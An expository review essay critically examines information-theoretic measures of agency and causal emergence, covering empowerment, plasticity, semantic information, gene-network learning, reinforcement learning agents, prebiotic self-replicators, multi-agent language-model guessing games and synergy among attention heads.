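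Suppose a robot on a long track can step left, step right or stay where it is, and always observes its position. After three moves it can be in any of seven places, so its empowerment is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If it starts next to a wall, it can reach only four places, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If its wheels jam, its empowerment is zero. The barometer's empowerment is also zero, because moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

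Empowerment describes what an agent could do, so a robot that never moves has as much empowerment as an identical robot that explores constantly, provided both are in the same place and could make the same moves. A* and A instead describe what the agent's actual state predicts about its actual future.

### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) pairs empowerment with plasticity, a measure of how much an agent's observations affect its actions. Both use directed information, which adds up over time how much one sequence's past helps predict the next item in a second sequence, beyond what the second sequence's own past predicts. Empowerment measures this from actions to observations, and plasticity measures it from observations to actions. The paper's version of directed information also lets the analyst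 choose different time intervals for the actions and the observations.

The main result follows from a symmetry. Here, an agent is any rule that turns the history so far into the probabilities of its next action, and an environment is any rule that does the same for the next observation. Each one's output is the other's input, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice. A player with more chips can make more kinds of bet, which raises that player's empowerment and gives the opponent more to respond to.

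Empowerment and plasticity also limit each other. Over a given stretch of interaction, the mutual information between actions and observations equals the influence of actions on observations plus the influence of observations on actions. With one binary action and one binary observation at each of ten steps, that total cannot exceed 10 bits, so an agent with 10 bits of empowerment over those steps has no plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the light is random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can only respond, while at the other end the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. An agent can still alternate between learning and control, because the limit applies only within the same stretch of time.

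They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. This conflicts with using unique prediction as the standard. Of the four one-bit agents, only the keeper predicts something about its own future that its environment does not. But nothing outside the keeper affects it, so if its state is also its action, its plasticity is zero.

Plasticity is zero in every fully deterministic environment, even for an agent that reacts to everything it observes. In a fixed maze, for example, a walker's earlier moves determine everything it sees, so its observations don't help predict its next move once those earlier moves are known. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring effects on the agent's internal state instead, since a walker with limited memory may forget its earlier moves and find the maze surprising.

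### Information that keeps a system going

An agent can have a lot of information about its surroundings that is of no use to it. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to measure only the information that helps a system keep existing, which they call semantic information. They find it by experimenting on a model of the system and its environment.

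They start with many possible pairings of a system with its surroundings and scramble them, so that each system is in surroundings it has no information about. They then let time pass and compare how well the systems survive with and without the scrambling. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean would be much the same an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food will often starve if moved to a different forest. The birds' information about their surroundings therefore has a high survival value, and the rocks' and hurricanes' information has almost none. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

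The amount of semantic information in a system is the least information that preserves its chances of survival in full, which can be calculated by scrambling only some of what the system knows. In one simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three central places, so distinguishing among those three doesn't improve its chances. It needs to know only whether the food is far to the left, far to the right or nearby, which takes 1.37 bits, so about 60% of its information is meaningful.

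This measure covers information the system has at the start, such as the birds' memories. A second version scrambles the transfer entropy from the environment to the system, so it covers information the system acquires later, as when a bacterium senses food while swimming.

Scrambling can also settle cases that recordings can't. If an agent and its environment always match, pairing the agent with a different environment shows which of the two the agent's next state depends on. Scrambling requires a model of the system or the ability to experiment on it.

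The results also depend on how the analyst defines continued existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, so a system persists to the extent that it stays within a narrow range of states. They admit this measure does not guarantee that the system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. Survival is a narrow test of what matters to an agent. By this test, a chess program that keeps running whether it wins or loses has no semantic information about the board, however well it plays.

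### Who draws the border?

To compute G-autonomy or transfer entropy, the analyst first decides which variables belong to the agent and which are external, and the score does not show whether that choice was good. Ay and colleagues tested their measure on several systems, including the gliders in the Game of Life, and concluded that even the "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment is open to question. Empowerment and plasticity require a list of possible actions and a list of possible observations in advance. Neither measure shows which side is the agent, because swapping the two lists turns every environment into an agent.

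In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues proposed finding the border by enlarging the system one piece at a time and stopping when its prediction of its own future no longer improved. But A* and A never fall as a system grows, and adding an unrelated coin that lies untouched raises A* by a full bit. In the 2020 version, they acknowledge that the measures cannot locate precise borders without some penalty for size.

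Environmental determination can fall when the border moves outwards. It is 1 bit for one of the two devices that swap bits and 0 for the pair, which correctly suggests that the devices belong together. But it is also 0 for the whole world, because the whole world has no environment.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter rule to groups of species. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. Mutual information between a group's present and future never falls when the group grows, so the second condition requires a score that takes size into account. The search still covers only what someone has recorded. Krakauer made a similar point when he told the Santa Fe Institute, "What we find depends on what the observer is capable of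 seeing." The study's model also leaves out non-living influences.

Exact copies create another difficulty, because no measure of their contents can show whether they are two individuals or one. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) looks for individuals in cellular automata, grid simulations like the Game of Life, using the length of the shortest program that could produce a pattern. To handle copies, it measures how much information the patterns share when they are deliberately disturbed.

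Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist choose the border between agent and environment, but they also suggest identifying agents automatically, by searching for the division of the world and the timescale that give the most semantic information. They leave this search, and the choice of what to maximise, to future work. The search would not select the whole world, because there would be nothing outside it to have information about. It could still select systems that are too large. If it maximised the survival value of information, two similar birds in separate forests, treated as one system, would score twice as high as one bird, because the entropies of independent systems add up.

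## Does the measure rise as a system learns?

Learning offers a natural test of causal emergence, because researchers can score the same system before and after it learns. In 2025, Pigozzi and colleagues scored computer models of 29 gene regulatory networks before, during and after training. In these networks, genes and proteins raise or lower one another's activity, and the models use equations based on laboratory findings to describe how their levels change over time. They found that training increased the networks' causal emergence.

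### Gene networks that learn by association

The training was modeled on Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Food makes a dog salivate and a bell does not, but a dog that has heard the bell at enough meals will salivate at the bell alone. In a gene network, the researchers choose one component as the response, a second that already changes it (the "food"), and a third that doesn't (the "bell"). They stimulate the "food" and the "bell" together, then test whether the "bell" alone can now change the response.

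In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2023), Biswas, Clawson and Levin tested gene network models for several kinds of memory. In one test, they stimulated only the "food" component, stopped after a delay, and checked whether the response stayed changed. They reported that the networks' memories withstand noise and last for long periods.

Training changes the networks' levels of activity but not their wiring or equations. Hoel's effective information should therefore stay the same, because it depends on what would follow from every possible state. The score that Pigozzi and colleagues use can change because it depends only on the states the network passes through. They take the increase as a sign that learning strengthens an agent that emerges over its parts. A more modest reading is that training moves the network into a range of activity where its parts jointly predict more than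 they do separately.

Training also stimulates the network repeatedly, and the stimulation alone might raise the score. A control experiment could test this by giving a network the same stimuli at separate times, so that it has nothing to associate.

A later preprint, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, describes a method for finding stimuli that erase a network's memory, again without rewiring, and reports that the gains in causal emergence remained after the memory was gone. A network that has learned and forgotten an association can therefore score higher than it did before training, although it lacks the association at both times. The preprint interprets this as a ratchet, in which learning integrates a network and forgetting does not undo the integration. But erasing a memory requires more stimulation, so the result is also consistent with the score reflecting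 how much stimulation a network has received. The preprint also reports that networks with higher causal emergence learned better, which stimulation alone would not obviously explain.

Pigozzi and colleagues sorted the networks into five groups by how their scores responded to training. The groups correlated with biological categories but did not match the usual ways of describing a network's structure and function. The correlation rests on few cases, since the 29 networks average fewer than six per group. The researchers suggest that evolution favours the increase in scores, but an increase in evolved networks supports this only if random networks gain less from the same training.

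*Communications Biology* published a correction to the study on 23 February 2026. Pigozzi and Levin cite the corrected version in their later work and still report that conditioning raised the networks' causal emergence, so the main finding apparently stands.

### Evolved animals, injured brains and reservoirs

In an earlier study, Edlund and colleagues (2011) evolved simulated animals, or "animats", and found that integrated information increased with fitness. They measured it with Tononi's Φ, which differs from the score used for the gene networks, and Pigozzi and Levin point out that the study used only one task. The increase also occurred over many generations of evolution, which need not involve any learning within an animat's lifetime.

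Luppi and colleagues (2023) used the same score as Pigozzi and Levin and found lower values in the brain activity of patients with brain injuries than in that of healthy people. Pigozzi and Levin's reinforcement learning paper describes this as capturing a loss of "awareness", while *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) cites the same study as an example of detecting "human agency in the brain". A serious brain injury can impair awareness, memory, movement and much else, so we can't tell from the patients' lower scores which of these the measure tracks.

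*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) studies reservoir computers, which feed a signal into a fixed network of connected units and train only a readout that converts the network's activity into a prediction of the signal. The study used simulated evolution to tune the network's general settings. Selecting for accurate prediction increased emergence, and selecting for emergence improved prediction. Training on more data also increased emergence. The paper speculates that human evolution may have favoured emergent brain dynamics, since synergy makes up a larger share of the interactions between brain regions in humans than in macaques.

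Training changes only the readout, not the network behind it, so the extra emergence that comes with more data must involve the readout. A readout that gets better at following a predictable signal becomes more predictable itself, which may raise the score. Selecting for emergence could improve prediction for the same reason. To test whether predictability alone explains the higher score, one could compare the trained readout with an equally predictable feature of the network that is unrelated to the task.

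### Six tasks and 240 training runs

Reinforcement learning does change the network itself. An agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to increase future reward. Pigozzi and Levin studied agents whose networks have two stages. The first turns what the agent observes into the activity of 64 neurons, called the latent representation, and the second turns that activity into an action. They scored these neurons mainly because their number is the same in every task, while the format of the actions varies.

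The experiments used six tasks, from keeping a pole upright to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and two kinds of network. One kind had no memory, and the other had a gated recurrent unit, an added block that carries information from one step to the next.

The experiments also used two learning algorithms for each task. One was always Proximal Policy Optimization, which learns from the agent's current behaviour. The other, which could also reuse older experience, was Soft Actor-Critic in the four tasks with continuous actions, such as applying a force of any size, and Deep Q-Network in the two where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions.

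Pigozzi and Levin did 10 runs for each combination of task, network and algorithm, 240 in total, each lasting a million steps. At regular checkpoints, they froze the network and recorded its activity in 10 test episodes. They calculated causal emergence throughout each episode and took the median as that episode's score.

They count 21 checkpoints per run, which gives 240 × 21 × 10 = 50,400 episodes. But they also say they recorded a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, which would make 201 per run. An interval of 50,000 steps fits the total. The difference affects how much information they had about early training, because the first fifth of a run contains 5 checkpoints at the longer interval and 41 at the shorter one.

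### What reward alignment measures

Pigozzi and Levin did not simply ask whether the score went up. They described how it changed over time with eight statistics, including its spread, its trend, the number of its peaks and the distance between them. They then calculated what they call reward alignment:

1. Compress the statistics into a point with two coordinates, e, using principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most.
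2. Fit a linear model that predicts reward from the two coordinates. Its coefficients form an arrow, w, that points in the direction in which predicted reward increases fastest.
3. Compare that arrow with the direction in which the point actually moved.

For global alignment, the movement is from the first point, e₀, to the last, e_T:

global alignment = w·(e_T − e₀) / (‖w‖ ‖e_T − e₀‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Local alignment is the average of the same cosine computed at each step.

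| Environment | What the agent does | Global alignment | Local alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keeps a pole upright | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| LunarLander | Fires engines to land near a pad | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Walks on two legs in two dimensions | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Walker2D | Walks with a two-legged body of seven parts | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Ant | Controls a four-legged body of nine parts | 0.49 | 0.02 |
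| Crafter | Gathers resources and fends off enemies | −0.95 | 0.00 |

Pigozzi and Levin conclude that learning slowly reorganises the network in a direction linked to reward, while changes from one step to the next are noisy or cancel out. They suggest that Crafter's negative value may come from agents spending more time on early exploration.

None of these values shows that causal emergence rose. An agent could move in the direction of higher reward because its score developed more peaks or varied more widely, even if its average fell.

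A positive value is also easy to get. The numerator, w·(e_T − e₀), is the change in reward that the fitted model predicts between the start and the end. Alignment is therefore positive whenever the model predicts a higher reward at the end, which is likely for any agent that has learned something. For example, if the only coordinate is the temperature of the computer room, and the room happens to cool while reward rises, the model gives temperature a negative coefficient. The change in temperature is also negative, so the product is positive and the alignment is 1, although the temperature has nothing to do with learning.

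Pigozzi and Levin tried to prevent this by removing straight-line trends over time from both the coordinates and the reward. They report similar results with and without this step. But reward often climbs quickly at first and then levels off, and subtracting a straight line does not remove that bend. If the room cools quickly and then levels off in the same way, its temperature still has an alignment of 1.

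Their comparisons with other quantities fit this concern. Causal emergence had significantly higher global alignment than random projections, but not significantly higher than standard measures of the network's activity, such as its entropy or overall magnitude. Pigozzi and Levin infer that causal emergence summarises information scattered across many weaker signals. A simpler explanation is that many features of a network change as it learns, and this method tends to align any of them with reward.

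The period the alignment covers is also uncertain. Pigozzi and Levin define T as the length of an episode but interpret the results as changes over training. The network is frozen during a test episode, so alignment there would be evidence about behaviour but not about learning.

Their code is public, so others should be able to settle this and check whether the calculation also lacks the logarithm missing from the printed formula. Leaving it out lowers the emergence capacity of the two-part Gaussian model worked through earlier from 0.193 nats to 0.085.

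### Predicting the final reward

The second main test avoids the problems of alignment. Pigozzi and Levin tested whether measurements from the first 20% of training predict the reward at the end. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to four-fifths of the runs and predicted the final reward of the rest. They repeated this until they had predicted every run, and checked how well the predicted ranking of the runs matched the actual one.

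They compared causal emergence with five standard measures of the network's activity: entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, magnitude and effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. Causal emergence predicted final reward significantly better than the best single one of these in all six tasks. It predicted reward less well than the five combined in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the five improved the prediction in three tasks and did not worsen it in the other three.

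The improvement in three tasks is the study's best evidence that causal emergence provides information about learning that the usual measures don't. But the comparison leaves out the most obvious predictor, the reward the agent earned in the first 20% of training. An agent that has learned to walk by then will probably walk well at the end. Anyone training an agent already knows its early reward, so another early indicator is useful only if it improves on that.

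The mix of runs may also have made prediction easier. Each task has 40 runs, which differ in their networks and algorithms as well as their random starting points. If one algorithm usually earns more reward in a task, anything that reveals which algorithm trained the network will help predict the reward. Pigozzi and Levin report one result per task. Testing each algorithm separately would remove this possibility, but it would leave only 20 runs per test, or 10 with a single kind of network.

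They also supplied causal emergence to the random forest as a set of descriptive statistics, but do not make clear whether they did the same for each of the five standard measures. If they supplied only a single summary of each, causal emergence had an advantage in the one-to-one comparison simply because it gave the forest more inputs.

Pigozzi and Levin interpret the prediction results, like the alignment results, as a sign that causal emergence compresses several weaker signals into one. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that causal emergence rarely correlated with any of the five measures within a run. The average of five unrelated quantities has a correlation of about 0.45 with each of them. Over 21 checkpoints, a correlation of that size would be statistically significant in roughly half of the runs, but they found significant correlations in at most 6%. Causal emergence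 could still combine the five measures in some more complicated way, but the low correlations and the improvement in three tasks better fit the idea that it carries some separate information.

The low correlations are slightly odd. At the 5% threshold that Pigozzi and Levin used, chance alone should produce a significant correlation in about 2 of every 40 runs, but for most pairs of task and measure, almost no runs showed one. A correction for multiple testing could explain this, though they do not mention making one.

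### How much of the change is in the agent?

Alignment did not differ significantly between the networks with memory and those without. In a network without memory, activity at one step affects the next only through the environment. If such networks give the same results as networks with memory, the scores may reflect the agent's surroundings as much as its own organisation.

Learning changes those surroundings. A robot that has learned a steady gait receives a regular, repeating stream of observations, while one that keeps falling over does not. A robot's causal emergence could change for that reason alone. One could test this by feeding the recorded observations from a single episode to the network as it was early and late in training. Any difference in the score would then come from the network. If the walking robots' early and late scores differed much less in this test than they did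 originally, that would suggest the measure had mostly reflected the rhythm of the walk.

### Raising and lowering the score on purpose

Pigozzi and Levin did not alter causal emergence in the reinforcement learning agents, so they could not test whether it helps the agents learn. They did alter it in their other 2026 study, *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, which simulates the chemistry that might have preceded life.

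The simulation follows a cluster that starts with 40 molecules, drawn from 100 possible types. Molecules join and leave at random, and some types speed up the arrival or departure of others. When the cluster reaches 80 molecules, it splits in two, and the simulation continues with one of the halves, for up to 100 generations. Some clusters settle into a mixture of molecules that recurs from one generation to the next. The researchers call these clusters self-replicators because they pass on their mixture without genes.

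Over 100 simulations, causal emergence showed no overall upward trend, but it spiked in most runs. In 57 runs it was significantly higher while the cluster was replicating than at other times. Pigozzi and Levin also trained a neural network to use the scores from the first quarter of a run to predict when the cluster would replicate in the rest. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on the mixture of molecules, changes in the mixture or the flows between types.

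They then repeated the simulations, but after every split they tried adding or removing each type of molecule and made whichever change raised causal emergence the most. In a third set of simulations, they made the change that lowered it the most.

| Treatment | Persistence (steps) | Share of steps spent replicating | Consistency | Time to first replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise causal emergence | 874 | 88% | 0.52 | 36% |
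| No intervention | 716 | 88% | 0.38 | 37% |
| Lower causal emergence | 559 | 80% | 0.42 | 40% |

Persistence is the total time a cluster spends replicating, and consistency is the correlation between the mixtures at consecutive steps. Pigozzi and Levin conclude that causal emergence is a "control knob" for self-replication.

The results support a weaker conclusion. Raising the score did not make the first replicator appear noticeably sooner or increase the share of the whole run spent replicating, although that share did rise over the generations. Persistence rose by 22%, but this may only mean that the runs took more steps. If a cluster spends 874 steps replicating and these make up 88% of the total, the run lasts about 990 steps, compared with about 810 without the intervention. Pigozzi and Levin say that lowering the score worsened all four properties, but consistency was higher with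 the score lowered than with no intervention.

If the first replicator appears 37% of the way through an average run, clusters can spend at most 63% of their steps replicating, not 88%. At least one of the 37% and 88% figures must be a share of something other than the whole run.

Even without these problems, the experiment could not isolate causal emergence. Adding or removing a molecule changes the cluster's mixture, which determines whether the cluster counts as a self-replicator. The change that raises the score the most might also bring the mixture closer to one that recurs. Comparing the treatment that raises the score with the one that lowers it helps, because both make one change per generation. A stronger control would change the mixture just as much but leave the score unchanged. Eberhardt and Lee's objection about total cholesterol also applies, since the effect of raising the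 score may depend on which molecule the researchers add or remove.

The soup and the reinforcement learning agents may have been scored with different measures. For the soup, Pigozzi and Levin define Φʳ as what the whole predicts about the future minus the sum of what the parts separately predict. With two parts, this equals synergy minus redundancy. The agents' score counts all the synergy and subtracts nothing. In the two-part Gaussian model, the soup's definition gives −0.125 nats and the agents' gives 0.193 nats.

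## Can the measure find agents among language models?

In the reinforcement learning experiments, Pigozzi and Levin knew from the start which network was the agent. With language models this is often unclear. An agent might consist of only some of a model's components, or several models working together might form a single collective agent, with each model as a part. A measure that compares wholes with parts could help detect either kind of agent, but evidence about one kind is not evidence about the other.

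### Ten players and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of language models with a guessing game. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could see only their own past guesses, and they could not send messages or find out how many others were playing.

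Players who all reason alike usually fail. If the target is 73, ten guesses of 7 add up to 70 and ten guesses of 8 add up to 80, so identical players swing between too low and too high. The group can win if seven players choose 7 and three choose 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a short biography for each player, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt kept the biographies and told players to think about what the others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Any division of roles under this prompt may therefore be partly a result of the instructions.

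For the analysis, each player's state was its guess minus an equal share of the target, sorted into "high" or "low". Riedl calculated three main quantities:

- Pairwise synergy is the emergence capacity of two players, calculated from their guesses. A group's score is the median over all pairs.
- Ψ takes the group's error (the total minus the target) as the macro feature and the single players as the parts.
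- Triplet information is how well three players' guesses together predict the group's next error. Riedl also checked how much each triplet adds to the best pair within it.

Short games make such estimates too high, because chance patterns look like predictions. Riedl therefore compared each game with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps the players' guesses within each round, which leaves the round's total unchanged but removes lasting differences between players. Another rearranges the rounds in blocks, which disrupts the order of events. Riedl also removed straight-line trends from the guesses and, as a stricter check, the behaviour expected from simulated players that follow a fixed binary search.

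### Which groups acted as one?

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. A low p-value means that scores this far above the control would be unlikely by chance. The two middle columns come from an analysis with three bins instead of two.

| Prompt | Groups with significant pairwise synergy | Pairwise synergy, trends removed (p) | Pairwise synergy, binary search removed (p) | Ψ (p) | Triplet information (p) |
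|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | 0.0004 | 0.999 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.974 |
| Persona | 44% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.896 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.846 |
| Theory of mind | 18% | 0.991 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Overall, 32% of groups had significant pairwise synergy, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The theory-of-mind groups had the lowest share but stood out on triplet information. Riedl compares the other groups to a gas that never settles and concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives".

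Triplet information is ordinary mutual information, so it counts redundancy as well as synergy. In the theory-of-mind groups, triplets carried almost no information beyond that in their best pairs, and Riedl describes the groups' shared state as robust but "informationally redundant". The groups that look most like collectives therefore stand out on a measure that isn't specific to causal emergence. On pairwise synergy and Ψ, the evidence of emergence was mostly weaker in these groups than in those Riedl calls uncoordinated.

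The choice of control can also reverse the result. After Riedl removed trends, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy, but the theory-of-mind groups did not. After Riedl removed binary search, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it. Riedl prefers the second control because it removes what players would do just by following the feedback. That is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three prompts.

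The paper also describes the block shuffle in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the shuffle preserves each player's own dynamics and breaks the alignment between players. In the appendix, it moves all the players' rounds together, which does roughly the opposite. If the appendix is right, players who never influence one another could pass the test. For example, ten people in separate rooms might make guesses that each wander slowly up and down. Rearranging the rounds breaks up the wandering, so earlier rounds predict later ones better in the real record than in the shuffled one. Under the redundancy formulas that Riedl uses, some of that extra prediction counts as synergy, as it does for two untouched coins.

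Riedl repeated the analysis with minimum mutual information, which is a generous choice for measuring synergy. Riedl calls it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but the data fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a formula that gives more redundancy must also give more synergy.

The results for Ψ are hard to interpret too. Only 3.5% of groups had a significant Ψ individually, which is fewer than chance would produce, yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 3.3% of groups were significant and the combined p-value was 1. The combined result must depend on something other than the share of significant groups, perhaps a few extreme values. With two bins, Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit, but the highest value after the correction for short games was 4.9, so most of that value came from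 the correction.

Even a flawless test would not show where the coordination comes from. The game software adds up the guesses and tells every player whether the total was too high, so the group's error influences all the players whether or not they coordinate. One could check for this effect by giving a group the feedback recorded from another group's game. The players receiving it could not affect one another even indirectly, so any score they still earned would come from receiving the same feedback.

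Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so the more collective groups did not clearly play better. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that players need to share a goal while contributing different things. The experiment did not test whether a group outperforms a single model.

Riedl repeated the game with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt. In three of them, groups with the theory-of-mind prompt won less often than groups with personas alone. Groups of the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, won 61% of games with that prompt and 59% without it. Qwen3, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often got stuck. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it would reread the instructions endlessly without concluding that the other players had changed their guesses. Riedl fixed this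 by telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. That instruction makes guesses persist, which may partly explain why, of the four models, Qwen3's groups showed the strongest evidence of pairwise synergy.

Riedl warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, because very simple systems can have synergy too. The study's evidence that prompts change how predictable a group is is stronger than its evidence that ten models have become one agent.

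### The middle layers of a model

Inside a single model, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) mostly chose attention heads, which bring information from earlier text into the word the model is working on. In one model they instead used "experts", sub-networks that the model switches between. They counted each generated token, a word or a piece of one, as a time step.

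They recorded 100-token answers to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining humans who live underwater. At each token, they reduced each attention head's output, a long list of numbers, to its overall size. They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads and kept only causal decoupling (Syn→Syn) and Red→Red, so their synergy score leaves out downward causation.

Heads in the middle layers had relatively more synergy, and those in the early and late layers had relatively more redundancy. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In copies of Pythia-1B saved throughout training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a "synergistic core" and compare it with a similar region in the human brain.

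They then found that switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching heads off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on competition mathematics more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered it least. When they retrained half the heads of a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning, retraining the synergistic half improved accuracy more than retraining a random half or the redundant half. The choice made no significant difference when the model learned from worked solutions instead.

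Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern using ten school mathematics questions and the same kind of parts and time step. They ranked heads by Syn→Syn minus Red→Red. Accuracy fell most when they removed the top-ranked heads, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the bottom-ranked heads. When they measured only the blocks that process each token separately, synergy rose gradually with depth. Adding attention produced a clearer peak in the middle layers.

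A different measure gives compatible results for early layers. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that every group of three attention heads it scored was redundant in GPT-2, BERT and a third model.

The removal experiments show that these rankings identify heads that matter, but not that the heads matter because they work together. Zhang and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which can make two heads that do not interact look purely synergistic, like the two untouched coins. A head could rank highly just because its activity is steady and unrelated to that of other heads. One could check this by pairing one head's record from one answer with another head's record from a different answer. If these pairs scored as high as pairs from the same answer, the score would not be measuring cooperation.

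The position of the heads could also explain the result. Most high-ranking heads are in the middle layers, and the random heads came from across the network. If damage to the middle layers is generally worse, any ranking that favours those layers will do well. Comparing high-ranking and low-ranking heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

Neither study looks for an agent. The core appears in averages over many prompts, so it does not distinguish a model pursuing a long task from one correcting a sentence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, still treats the core as relevant evidence because the corresponding structure in the human brain breaks down under anaesthesia. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and say they are not claiming that language models and brains are biologically equivalent.

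### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

The studies of groups and of single models use the same mathematics to answer different questions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want that mathematics to become the standard. They argue that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" so loosely that nobody can compare or dispute their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system "carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes".

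In the 2020 theory that Rosas helped develop, the target is the system's own future, but now someone has to choose the outcome. If a group of agents were working towards a goal that nobody had assigned, a researcher who scored the assigned task might find no synergy. An XOR gate can also meet the new condition, because its inputs have synergy about its output. Riedl and Rosas are defining emergence, so meeting their definition would not by itself make a system an agent.

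Riedl and Rosas apply the definition to attention heads, to Riedl's guessing groups and to people working with an AI. The last example draws on an earlier study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and with an AI's help. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI alone carries almost no information about success on those questions, so both its unique information and the redundancy must be close to zero. They also rule out the person's solo knowledge as the explanation, and attribute what remains to synergy.

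The argument depends on which variable represents the AI's contribution. If the variable is whether a person has access to the AI, the improvement shows that it predicts success. If the variable is what the AI writes during the conversation, the AI's failure on its own doesn't show that its words are uninformative, because a person's questions may draw out a useful answer. If the variable is how the AI performs when working alone, and the AI always fails, the variable never changes and so carries no information, including synergy. Riedl and Rosas add that the earlier study also estimated a PID directly and found positive synergy, which is better support than this argument.

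Riedl and Rosas expect some readers to object that simpler measures would do. They agree that researchers should keep using these measures, but reply that ordinary mutual information cannot distinguish shared from joint information. They say that O-information, which measures the net balance between redundancy and synergy, is easier to calculate for large systems, but that interpreting it still requires the distinction that PID draws. Other methods can show that an interaction involves more than pairs, or find useful large-scale variables, but they argue that those methods do not identify what type of information the interaction carries about a target.

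A broader objection is that attention heads, teams of models and human–AI pairs have little in common apart from the formula used to measure them. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is an empirical question and offer testable predictions. For example, they expect a reasoning model to have less synergy in each pass through its network than an ordinary model, because it combines some information through the text it writes instead.

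In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) study the reasoning that language models write out. They treat the reasoning steps as the parts and the final answer as the target. If one step calculates 3x, the next calculates 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y, the two steps have synergy about the answer. A step that only repeats earlier work is redundant. Their score detected repetitive steps over 10 percentage points more accurately than the methods they compared it with. It doesn't measure whether the network that produces the text is integrated, although the underlying mathematics is the same.

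### Searching without labels

All these studies start with a list of parts. A method for discovering agents would have to work out which variables belong together. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft from February, proposes the following procedure:

1. Start with a table of the probabilities of moving between the system's states, and calculate Hoel's effective information for many ways of merging those states.
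2. Choose the description with the most effective information.
3. At that scale, find a simple network of subsystems exchanging messages that reproduces the table. The method penalises both inaccurate predictions and complicated networks.
4. Treat clusters with strong internal links and weak external links as agents.

The boundary of each cluster should form a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside, so that

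I(inside;outside|boundary) = 0.

For an animal, the boundary might be its senses and muscles. The draft argues that evolution, or any similar selection for persistence, favours systems with strong control over their future, and that such control produces both high effective information and clean boundaries. If so, the two searches should find the same agents.

The draft includes diagrams but no experiments. Its four-state example table is there to show what such a table looks like. Unmerged, the table has 1.23 bits of effective information, and every way of merging its states gives 1 bit or less, so the procedure would stay at the most detailed scale. Checking every grouping is also impractical for anything as large as a language model.

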